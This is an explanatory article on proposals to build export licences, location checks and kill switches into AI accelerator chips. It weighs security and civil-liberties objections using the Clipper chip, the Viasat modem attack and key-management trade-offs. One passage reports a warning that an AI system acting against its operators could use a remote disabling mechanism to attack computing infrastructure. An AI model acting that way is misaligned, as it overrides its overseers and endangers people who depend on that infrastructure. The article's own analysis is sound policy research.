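# Security and civil-liberties objections to AI chip kill switches and on-chip governance, and the replies

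## What on-chip controls would do and who is arguing about them

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and later found well suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, for a single training run.

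On-chip governance means giving AI chips features, in hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device), that report, limit or block the chips' use under rules set by someone other than the owner. Supporters hope to use these features to enforce export law and, later, limits on dangerous AI development. Opponents reply that a feature capable of stopping an owner's chip is a backdoor, a means of access or control that bypasses the owner's security, even if its makers announce it.

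### Why governments want control after the sale

Regulators are interested in chips because, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, chips can't be copied and sent across borders in seconds, and only a few factories can make advanced ones. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia dominates the design of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect phones, cars or laptops.

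The United States has used this leverage since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls work at the moment of sale but are weak afterwards. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. A smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to expose it. In one case the paper describes, a smuggler founded a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

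How much of this goes on is uncertain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, relays an estimate that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, and an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Nvidia had deliberately downgraded the chips in the first figure, so it does not measure the smuggling of the company's best products. A control built into Nvidia's GPUs would not affect the chips in the second, which front companies are alleged to have ordered directly from the manufacturer.

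Smuggling is the immediate problem, but some governance researchers see a larger one in how chips are used. Export controls sort buyers by country and company because officials cannot see what a buyer does with a chip. If chips could enforce rules, those rules could apply to use instead, for instance to any training run above a certain size. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities and said that chips with such features might be exempt from the export controls. That possible exemption gives chipmakers a commercial reason to build features they might otherwise resist.

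### What happens when a GPU starts up

On-chip controls reuse mechanisms that many chips already contain. The startup of a data-centre GPU is the easiest example to follow.

A small security processor on the GPU starts before anything else and runs a short program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory at the factory. Changing that program would require making a different chip. The program and its keys form the root of trust, which all the chip's other security checks depend on, so no later check can repair the damage if the program contains a mistake.

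The program loads the firmware, which sits in rewritable memory so that the manufacturer can fix bugs later. Malware could write to that memory too, so the chip first checks a public-key signature. The manufacturer uses a private key to compute this signature, a number, from the exact contents of the firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced the signature and that the file has not changed since. Forging the signature without the private key is impractical if the key is long enough. In this process, called secure boot, the firmware runs only if the check succeeds, and otherwise the start-up ends.

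The chip must store the public key where an attacker cannot rewrite it. Some designs keep it in read-only memory. Others use fuses, microscopic links that can be burned once and never restored. The pattern of burned and intact fuses encodes a fingerprint of the key and often a secret unique to that chip. Fuses can also record a minimum firmware version, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a security flaw but still carries a valid signature. For example, if version 6 fixes a flaw in version 5, the update can burn another fuse so that the chip permanently rejects version 5.

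A data centre's security team can use attestation to check remotely that a running GPU is genuine and unaltered. The team's server sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU combines the nonce with a fingerprint of its firmware and signs the result with its own private key, which the manufacturer has certified. This signed statement is the attestation. The nonce stops an impostor from recording a genuine attestation and replaying it later from a machine with altered firmware.

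These features normally protect the chip's owner. Google, for example, uses attestation to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A governance mechanism would use the same checks to restrict what the owner can do. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a design in which every high-performance data-centre chip has a hardened security module. The module would check that the firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip has a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip.

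In principle, this adds one more check at start-up. It also means the chip must be secured against its owner, who can probe it in a laboratory for as long as he likes. CNAS concedes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions of these features to withstand such attacks. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work to fix this.

### Six things a control can do to an owner

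The proposals differ greatly in how hard they press on the owner, and an objection that is fatal to one may hardly touch another.

| Control | Effect on the owner | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | The chip works normally; others learn roughly where it is | A periodic signal that the chip answers |
| Meter work | The chip works normally; a record of its computation builds up | Nothing, until someone asks for the record |
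| Limit clustering | The chip works, but communicates at full speed only with an approved group | Nothing, unless the limit changes |
| Slow the chip | The chip works at reduced speed | Depends on what triggers the slowdown |
| Stop when a licence expires | The chip works until its permission runs out | Fresh permission, again and again |
| Stop on command | The chip works until an order arrives | One order |

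Metering is the least familiar of these controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes several ways to do it. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already inside Nvidia's H100, which track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Another design scatters small security blocks across the chip, each of which allows work only until a usage allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But nobody had shown a working prototype, and Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development.

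Cluster limits rely on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of chips in constant communication. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a chip that exchanges data freely within a pre-authorised group and only slowly with anything else. They add that such a limit could also hamper workloads it was not meant to restrict. Slowing a chip is seldom proposed on its own. It is usually the milder penalty for some other breach, such as a lapsed licence.

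The controls in the last two rows of the table look alike but respond in opposite ways to losing outside contact. A chip that stops on command keeps running if no command gets through, so a smuggler can defeat the feature by cutting the network cable. That doesn't work on a chip that needs fresh permission to keep running, because it stops when none arrives, but an honest owner then depends on whoever issues the permission.

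### What people mean by "kill switch"

Public debate uses "kill switch" for nearly all of these controls, and for things that have nothing to do with chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* applies the term to OpenAI's internal procedure for pausing its own agents, a Salesforce product that cuts off an AI agent's credentials, and the CNAS chip with its operating licence, which appears there as the "ultimate kill switch".

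In the strict sense, a kill switch lets an outside party stop a chip from working by sending it a command. The CNAS licence is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. An offline licence is a signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work and can be delivered without a network link. Location checks and meters do not stop a chip by themselves.

Critics who call the licence a kill switch are still partly right. Knight (2024) reported in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that a government or international regulator could issue the CNAS licences and cut off an AI developer's training by refusing to renew one. For the chip's owner, that is a delayed shutdown. The length of the delay and whether a regulator can shorten it matter in practice, but neither "licence" nor "kill switch" conveys them.

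The AI Kill Switch Act adds to the confusion because it regulates companies that build AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Developers could presumably comply by using software to halt jobs on their servers, without any new feature on the GPU.

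Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) describes two tests for whether the bill covers an AI system. The computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company could be fined up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, and ten times as much if it ignored an emergency shutdown order. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

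The bill's coverage is so narrow that it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Days before the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

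The US government has already taken AI models offline without on-chip controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the order. Such an order works on a company within reach of US law, so the case for on-chip control is strongest when the chips' owner is beyond that reach.

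### The proposals since January 2024

Two reports in January 2024 gave the idea its present form. CNAS (2024) published one, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, on 8 January with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argued that much of the necessary technology was already in commercial chips, and that good designs need neither secret monitoring of users nor "back doors". They proposed starting with licences implemented through firmware updates for exports to risky destinations, then moving to chips that show visible evidence of tampering, and finally to chips that resist it. The research organisation RAND published the other report, on what it called hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. RAND suggested reusing the H100's counters, with extra logic so that a licence could set a maximum.

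In February, Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities covered these ideas in a wider survey of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI. In their version of remote enforcement, a co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews. They were much more guarded than CNAS. They called hardware enforcement "highly speculative", said its feasibility and robustness were unproven, and offered their examples as directions for investigation. They warned that attackers, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, and concluded that only an extremely high expected harm from AI might justify building one.

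Later work has been divided between what is possible soon and what would be secure. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argued that existing chips could support offline licences within a year if they had some fairly common security features. CNAS's December 2024 paper recommended country-level location checks, which it considered ready to implement, and further research for higher-stakes uses. It also warned about rushed designs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, considered a longer-term design in which a separate processor attached to each AI chip would let rival states verify one another's compliance with a treaty.

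Ansari's April 2026 review found that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. This is compatible with the CNAS claim about existing technology, because the parts are on the market but no version yet withstands attacks by the chip's owner.

### The parties and what each has at stake

Governance researchers, most of them at think tanks and universities, wrote nearly all the proposals. They want to have a tool ready before anyone urgently needs it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware changes take years, so research started only once a crisis begins will come too late.

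Governments want different things from that tool. US lawmakers mostly want to catch smugglers, and the Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering for the annual defence bill, concerns finding diverted chips rather than disabling them. Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned the work on treaty verification. In countries that buy chips, companies would run hardware under another state's rules, which raises concerns about sovereignty. Ansari counts these concerns among the main threats to the whole approach.

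Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in 2025. Its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is weak evidence, because Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It also concerns only tracking, and a company could consistently think that location checks are easy and remote shutdown is reckless.

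Chipmakers have commercial reasons both to oppose and to support on-chip controls. Customers abroad may avoid chips that a foreign government can restrict, but chips with controls might reach markets that are now closed. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips able to report their use would help a manufacturer stop customers from building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming GPUs in breach of its terms.

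Academic hardware security researchers have not opposed on-chip controls as a group. Several, including Vincent Immler of Oregon State University and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, co-wrote the O'Gara paper, which treats physical tampering by attackers as capable as a state and the leakage of owners' private data as unsolved research problems. Their field would also benefit from the public research funding that CNAS recommends.

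Cybersecurity policy groups and civil-liberties groups have a stake in whether a new control weakens the systems it sits in and who can use it against whom. Some of the best-known arguments are about older technology, so it is easy to overcount the opponents of on-chip controls. When Sastry and colleagues warn of the security risks of remote disabling, they cite a 2010 paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria about the remote off switch in smart electricity meters. The standard privacy example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access to private data. CNAS itself cites it as the design to avoid. These precedents apply to AI chips only to the extent that the designs are similar, and opposition to the Clipper chip does not imply a position on a GPU with an expiring licence.

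## The argument that a kill switch is a backdoor

The best-known case against shutdown features in AI chips is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. Reber was addressing both Chinese and US officials. China's internet regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and US Representative Bill Foster wanted AI chips that would not boot in unauthorized locations, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US group that has long opposed encryption backdoors, made much the same argument against the Chip Security Act.

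Together, their argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who obtains the authorised party's means of control, such as its keys, can use a control built for that party.
2. Extra logic with power over the rest of the chip brings extra flaws.
3. Nobody can patch a flaw in silicon once the chip has left the factory.
4. The same chips serve hospitals, traffic systems and defence, so a flaw would endanger people who have nothing to do with smuggling.

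If all four hold, a government that orders a kill switch aimed at foreign smugglers also weakens its own country's computers. Reber compares buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The argument applies better to the expiring licences that RAND and CNAS proposed in January 2024 than to the bill before Congress. O'Grady points out that the Senate version told two departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, and concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. This overstates the provision, which required a study and not the modifications themselves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal by an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing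 mechanism". O'Grady's fear that Congress might go further later is harder to dismiss, because expiring licences do have advocates.

### How far the premises hold for AI chips

Most of the evidence that outsiders can take over an official means of access comes from telephone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties wiretapped about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access interface of a switch owned by Vodafone Greece. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), an article by 15 computer scientists and security specialists, uses the incident to argue against mandating guaranteed police access to encrypted data. It is the standard statement of that argument.

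The harm a thief could do with a stolen key depends on how the AI chip is controlled. If the chip stops on command, a thief with the command key can stop it. If the chip has a dead man's switch, a thief with the licensing key can only issue licences, which would keep chips running that the regulator wanted to stop. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) finds that the danger to honest owners is the destruction of the licensing key. An attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently, because nobody could issue another licence. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy to protect from theft.

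Telephone networks also provide the best evidence that adding access to a system adds flaws. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested telephone switches that manufacturers had built to comply with wiretapping mandates, and Abelson and colleagues report that it found security problems in every one it tested. Because these were real products, they are stronger evidence than any thought experiment about chips. Their existence also undercuts Reber's claim that the policy of fixing vulnerabilities rather than creating them was until recently "universally held".

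But a licence check is much simpler than a wiretapping system. Abelson and colleagues concede that simple requirements can have simple solutions, such as a door lock. Petrie's design scatters security blocks across the chip, each guarding an essential operation. An owner who wants to run the chip without permission has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie says this reverses the usual rule that a defender must win every time and an attacker only once.

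The reversal doesn't help against sabotage. Petrie notes that a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the whole computation, so someone who wants to stop the chip might need a flaw in only one type of block. Petrie also recommends putting several different block designs on each chip so that no single vulnerability unlocks it, but each added design gives an honest owner's chip another way to fail. Petrie lists preventing such sabotage among the design's security goals, but most of the attacks in the paper are attempts to unlock chips.

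The premise about silicon is only partly true. Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that became public in 2018. Chipmakers couldn't rebuild the processors they had already sold, but they and operating-system makers blocked many of the attacks with updates that often slowed the processors. A control written in firmware is easier to repair than one in circuitry. CNAS also counts forced updates as a benefit of licensing, because an owner who must keep renewing a licence cannot put off security fixes forever.

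Firmware is also easier for a determined owner to attack, which is why Petrie's 2025 design fixes the regulator's public key in the circuit itself. But if a thief copies the matching private key, nobody can replace the public key on chips already sold. Petrie would use different keys for different batches, which would limit how many chips a stolen key affects but would not fix those chips. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic algorithm built into a chip becomes unsafe, the chip has to be replaced. O'Grady adds that security teams already struggle with flaws in products past the end of their supported life. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because making a control harder for smugglers to remove also makes it harder for legitimate owners, such as hospitals, to repair.

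Reber's list of endangered uses is the weakest part of his case. It covers uses of Nvidia's GPUs in general, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic management, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. The January report from CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences primarily for the specialised data-centre chips under export control, such as the H100, which casino machines do not need.

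A weaker version of the objection still holds, because a hospital or traffic authority that rents computing power may depend on data-centre chips without knowing which ones. O'Grady says lives could be at risk if the surrounding system had no proper way to shut down or switch to a backup, which will be true only in some places. The range of controlled chips can also grow. In October 2023, the US government extended its export controls to certain consumer GPUs, and the CNAS report allows for limited mechanisms on consumer devices if those devices come under such controls.

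### The Clipper chip and its 16-bit checksum

Reber and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access fails. The chip's history is more technical than either account, and it supports a different conclusion from O'Grady's.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to replace the encryption with a new system from the NSA. In April 1993 the Clinton administration made the system public. It ran on a chip called Clipper and used key escrow, in which the government kept copies of the keys needed to decrypt users' communications.

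Two telephones with Clipper chips first agreed on a session key, an 80-bit secret number for that call alone, and used it to encrypt the conversation. They also had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. This was a string of 128 bits with three parts:

- 32 bits gave the serial number of the sending chip.
- 80 bits held the session key, encrypted with a "unit key" unique to that chip.
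- 16 bits were a checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiver could detect an invalid field.

The chip encrypted all three parts with a "family key" that every compatible device shared. To listen in, investigators recorded the call and its LEAF, removed the outer encryption with the family key and read the serial number. Two federal agencies each held half of the unit key for that serial number. With legal authorisation, investigators obtained both halves, combined them, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

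This depended on users sending a genuine LEAF, so the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted one. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the 80 encrypted bits contained the session key.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, saw that a random 128-bit string would pass the 16-bit check about once in 65,536 tries. The NSA had given him prototypes of a computer card that used a chip from the same family. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes how he fed random strings to a card until it accepted one. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so a search would take about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards working in parallel. The other party's device would then accept the false LEAF and communicate normally, but a wiretapper who decrypted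 it would find random bits instead of the session key.

Blaze acknowledged that forty-two minutes was too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, but it was acceptable for email or stored files. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective of providing secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, found further attacks on Clipper and other escrow designs.

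Blaze showed that people could use the government's encryption while escaping the government's access. He says that none of his methods would let an attacker read encrypted traffic, and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the LEAF as a source of attack. O'Grady is therefore wrong to write that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Applied to AI chips, Blaze's result supports the worry that smugglers will get round a control, but it isn't evidence that hackers will turn the control against a hospital.

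A less famous passage in the same paper comes closer to that second worry. Blaze considered fixing the flaw by having devices limit the number of false LEAFs they would accept, perhaps destroying themselves after too many. He warned that this would greatly increase the risk of denial of service, because an adversary who could inject noise into a connection could use up the limit and disable an honest user's device. Some proposed AI chips would also destroy themselves if they detected tampering, and their designers face the same problem.

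In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze judged that key escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger mechanism than Clipper's checksum. The growing database of keys was an attractive target, the special hardware made otherwise cheap encryption expensive, and people had little reason to trust a secret cipher from the NSA. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on Clipper.

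### What carries over from encryption to availability

Clipper threatened the confidentiality of users' communications, while a disabling feature mainly threatens availability, the owner's ability to use the machine at all. A spy with a copy of the escrow database could have listened to calls for years without anyone noticing, including calls recorded before the theft. A shutdown is obvious at once, and owners can recover from it unless the attacker has bricked the chips (made them unusable, perhaps permanently). But the damage is immediate and could affect many owners at the same time.

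The division isn't perfect. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to leak data or manipulate computations, which implies that a poorly isolated control could threaten secrecy too.

Several objections in *Keys under doormats* apply only to encryption. Abelson and colleagues object that mandated access would force companies to abandon forward secrecy, which means deleting each session key after use so that a later theft does not expose earlier messages, but a licence check does not involve those keys. They also argue that wiretapping features are hard to test because they are used in secret. A licensing mechanism can be public, and owners can test it on their own machines. The flaw that Blaze found would not recur in a competent modern design, because a chip that checks a digital signature does not rely on a 16-bit checksum. An owner could reuse an old licence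 if a random 128-bit challenge repeated an earlier one, but Petrie puts the chance of that at about one in 10 to the power of 25.

The problem of protecting keys does apply to licence schemes, though they have an advantage. Security engineers normally protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues thought this impractical for police access, because investigators wanted data quickly. A regulator that issues licences on a schedule has more time, and it can stop a chip without a key by withholding the next licence. It could therefore require a quorum signature, which is valid only when a set number of independent key holders have signed.

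The advantage shrinks if licences are short and numerous. To calculate how often a challenge might repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day, which is two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. A key with that workload has to be in constant use on machines that the chips' owners can reach, so it can't be kept in a safe. This is much closer to the arrangement that Abelson and colleagues feared. Longer licences ease the problem but give a smuggler more time before the chip stops.

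The argument that backdoors lose foreign customers' trust applies almost unchanged to chip kill switches. Abelson and colleagues asked why German or French organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data when they could build local ones. O'Grady makes the same point about chips, predicting that some countries would turn to other suppliers, including Chinese firms. Publishing the design would address suspicions of hidden functions, but not a buyer's objection to the US government controlling the switch.

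### The signing keys that chipmakers already hold

Supporters of on-chip controls have a good reply, which is that chipmakers already have most of the power that critics fear. Secure boot lets them control what firmware a GPU runs, and according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that would need occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, roughly estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six.

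There are commercial precedents. Petrie points out that Nvidia itself restricted cryptocurrency mining on its chips in 2021, and thinks this was probably harder to build than a licence check because it had to distinguish mining from other work. CNAS reports that some firms already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely.

A thief who stole a chipmaker's signing key, or an employee who misused it, could make malicious firmware look genuine. Abelson and colleagues note that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. Owners of AI chips already face this risk, so what matters is how much a mandate would increase it.

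A kill switch would add some risk beyond that of firmware updates, partly because updates normally need the owner's cooperation. Since some owners of chips already sold may not want to install the new firmware, Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. A cautious data centre can test an update on a few machines first, or refuse it, and an attacker with the signing key still has to get the bad firmware onto the chips. By contrast, once a licence requirement is in place, the chips stop unless someone acts.

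A mandate would also add a second key holder. Petrie argues that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusals that would bring bad publicity. The regulator would therefore need its own key, and the chip's owner would depend on two institutions instead of one. A manufacturer that disabled its customers' chips would lose those customers, while a regulator might consider the same act a success. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement, and calls the objection political rather than technical.

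An attacker who wants to halt a chip currently has to write firmware that does it. Under a mandate, every chip would ship with a working shutdown routine, which accidents could also trigger. If the licensing service went offline for long enough, honest owners' chips would stop working without any attack. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

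Lastly, the owner could not remove the feature. When administrators learn of a flaw in a function they don't need, they can often switch the function off until a fix arrives. The law would forbid them from switching off the licence check, and the fuses that make a chip reject older firmware would prevent the owner from going back to the version without it.

Neither Petrie nor O'Grady estimates the size of the added risk, which must vary greatly with the design. A licence that lasts for months, under keys split among several holders, gives an attacker little that the manufacturer's signing key would not, while a command that can stop any chip at any moment gives much more. The fact that manufacturers already hold signing keys is a reasonable answer to the claim that any control would create a danger where none existed, but it does not justify every control.

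### Software that the owner controls

Reber anticipates the objection that people willingly accept remote-control features on their phones, such as the one that wipes a stolen device. He answers that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and calls a hardwired kill switch a permanent flaw that the user can't control.

Reber's objection conflates two distinctions, whether a restriction is in software or hardware and whether the owner can remove it. The first matters little. Petrie's 2024 licence needs no new circuitry, but the owner could not remove it, so it would have the property Reber objects to without being hardwired. Nvidia also evidently doesn't consider every fixed restriction a flaw, since Petrie quotes its own documentation advertising secure boot on the H100, and secure boot is beyond the user's control by design.

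The distinction between features that the owner controls and features that someone else imposes is sounder. A phone's owner decides whether to turn on remote wiping, which protects the owner against a thief, while an export licence serves a government against the owner. That difference remains whether or not the maker announces the feature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, but almost everyone calls Clipper's access field a backdoor even though the government announced it.

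Nvidia's test is also too strict for most enforcement tools to pass. The Action Fund uses Reber's sentence to defend location-checking software, which it describes as transparent and controlled by the chip's owner. But if the owner does control the software, a smuggler can turn it off, and if the law penalises turning it off, it is no longer optional in the sense Reber meant. A location check does have the advantage that it cannot stop the chip, whoever controls it.

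Nvidia has a large financial stake in this debate. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the company has said the H20 brings in billions of dollars of revenue a quarter in China, and that the Trump administration had granted it a waiver to resume those sales only weeks before Reber's post. That revenue is a reason to discount his warning that kill switches would "irreparably harm" America's economic and national security interests, for which he gives no figures. It is a weaker reason to doubt his points about keys and complexity, which Abelson and colleagues had made a decade earlier about other technology.

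## How a disabling feature could be used to shut down many chips at once

GPUs often break down, so data centres keep spares and save the progress of long jobs. A disabling feature adds a different kind of failure, in which one cause stops many chips at once. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers exploiting such a feature could "render all U.S. manufactured semiconductors useless". That overstates the risk, because the bill he criticises covers only certain advanced chips and the systems built on them, but data centres in the United States and allied countries use those chips too.

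### Why the chips would fail together

Suppose data centres run one million accelerators, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 100 chips fail each day, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of Np(1 − p), where N is the number of chips and p is the chance of failure). A day with 150 failures would be very unusual, and a day with 10,000 would practically never happen.

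If there were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a shared fault that stopped every chip, the long-run average would still be 100 failures a day. But the owners would go about 27 years on average without a failure, and then lose all million chips at once, including the spares.

On-chip controls create shared faults because the chips have to rely on the same keys and firmware. Every chip in a batch, and perhaps every chip of a given model, would hold the same public key to check the regulator's signature. Manufacturers also write one firmware image per model and distribute it from the same servers.

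Petrie's design has the same weakness, even though it puts thousands of security blocks on each chip. An owner would have to defeat the blocks separately, but they all need licences from the same authoriser. The licences also reach the blocks through a common channel on the chip, which a small built-in processor could manage. Petrie says this channel needs less demanding security because each block checks whatever it receives. Those checks protect against forged licences, but an attacker who corrupted the processor's firmware could still keep genuine licences from reaching any block.

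### Routes to a mass shutdown

An outsider might steal the authorisation key or take over the service that signs and distributes firmware. An insider might misuse legitimate access, an operator might make a mistake, or someone might destroy the key. Some of these events have opposite effects on the two main designs.

| What happens | Chip that stops on command | Chip with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
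| A thief copies the authorisation key | The thief can stop every chip that trusts the key | The thief can only issue licences, so chips keep running |
| An insider misuses access | Chips stop at once | Chips stop as their current licences run out |
| An attacker takes over the firmware service | New firmware can halt or ruin the chips | New firmware can halt or ruin the chips |
| An operator makes a mistake | One wrong order stops the chips | Wrongly refused licences stop the chips after a delay |
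| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Chips keep running and nobody can stop them | Chips stop for good |

Expiring licences therefore replace the danger of a stolen key with that of a lost one, and give honest people time to notice an error. Neither design prevents someone from disabling chips through their firmware.

The length of the stoppage matters as much as the number of chips. A halted chip can run again once it receives valid permission, but a bricked chip needs repair or replacement. Technicians may be able to reinstall overwritten firmware, but they can't repair burned-out circuits. Losing the licensing key would also disable the chips permanently, even though they would be physically undamaged.

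### The cost of a halt and of a permanent loss

The difference is easiest to see in money. To illustrate with round figures, suppose there are one million controlled accelerators, and each would earn $2 an hour in rent and cost $30,000 to replace.

- A halt costs 1,000,000 × 24 × $2 = $48 million a day.
- Permanent loss costs 1,000,000 × $30,000 = $30 billion.

A halt would have to last 625 days to cost as much as the hardware. The hardware cost doesn't include rent lost while waiting for new chips. If replacements arrived at a steady rate over 180 days, lost rent would add about $4.3 billion, and a manufacturer might need much longer than 180 days to produce a million extra accelerators.

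Rent is also a poor measure of what customers lose. An airline or a bank that runs a service on rented chips may pay far less for them than it would lose in an hour without the service. The additional loss depends on which customers use the chips and whether they have a backup, so applying a single multiplier to rent would be misleading.

### Modems, routers and office computers

No large fleet of AI chips with a governance feature exists yet, so nobody has shut one down through such a feature. The evidence about mass shutdowns comes from other devices that depend on a central operator.

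Early on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems lost their connection to the KA-SAT broadband network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how an attacker got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the system that managed the network, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline, along with a substantial number elsewhere in Europe. The largest wave of disconnections took about 45 minutes.

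The attack on Viasat's modems is the closest precedent for a chip that stops on command. Viasat found no tampering with the modems' software or firmware, and no evidence that the attacker had used the normal update process. The attacker gained the operator's authority over the modems, which then carried out the attacker's commands as they would have carried out the operator's. A factory reset could fully restore a modem, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks because that was the quickest way to get many customers back online.

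The second attack, between 25 and 27 October 2023, permanently disabled a large number of home and small-office routers belonging to customers of a single US internet provider. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, found that 49% of the provider's modems vanished from public internet scans. Customers could not fix the routers with a reset and had to replace them. The researchers could not recall any earlier attack that had forced the replacement of hundreds of thousands of devices.

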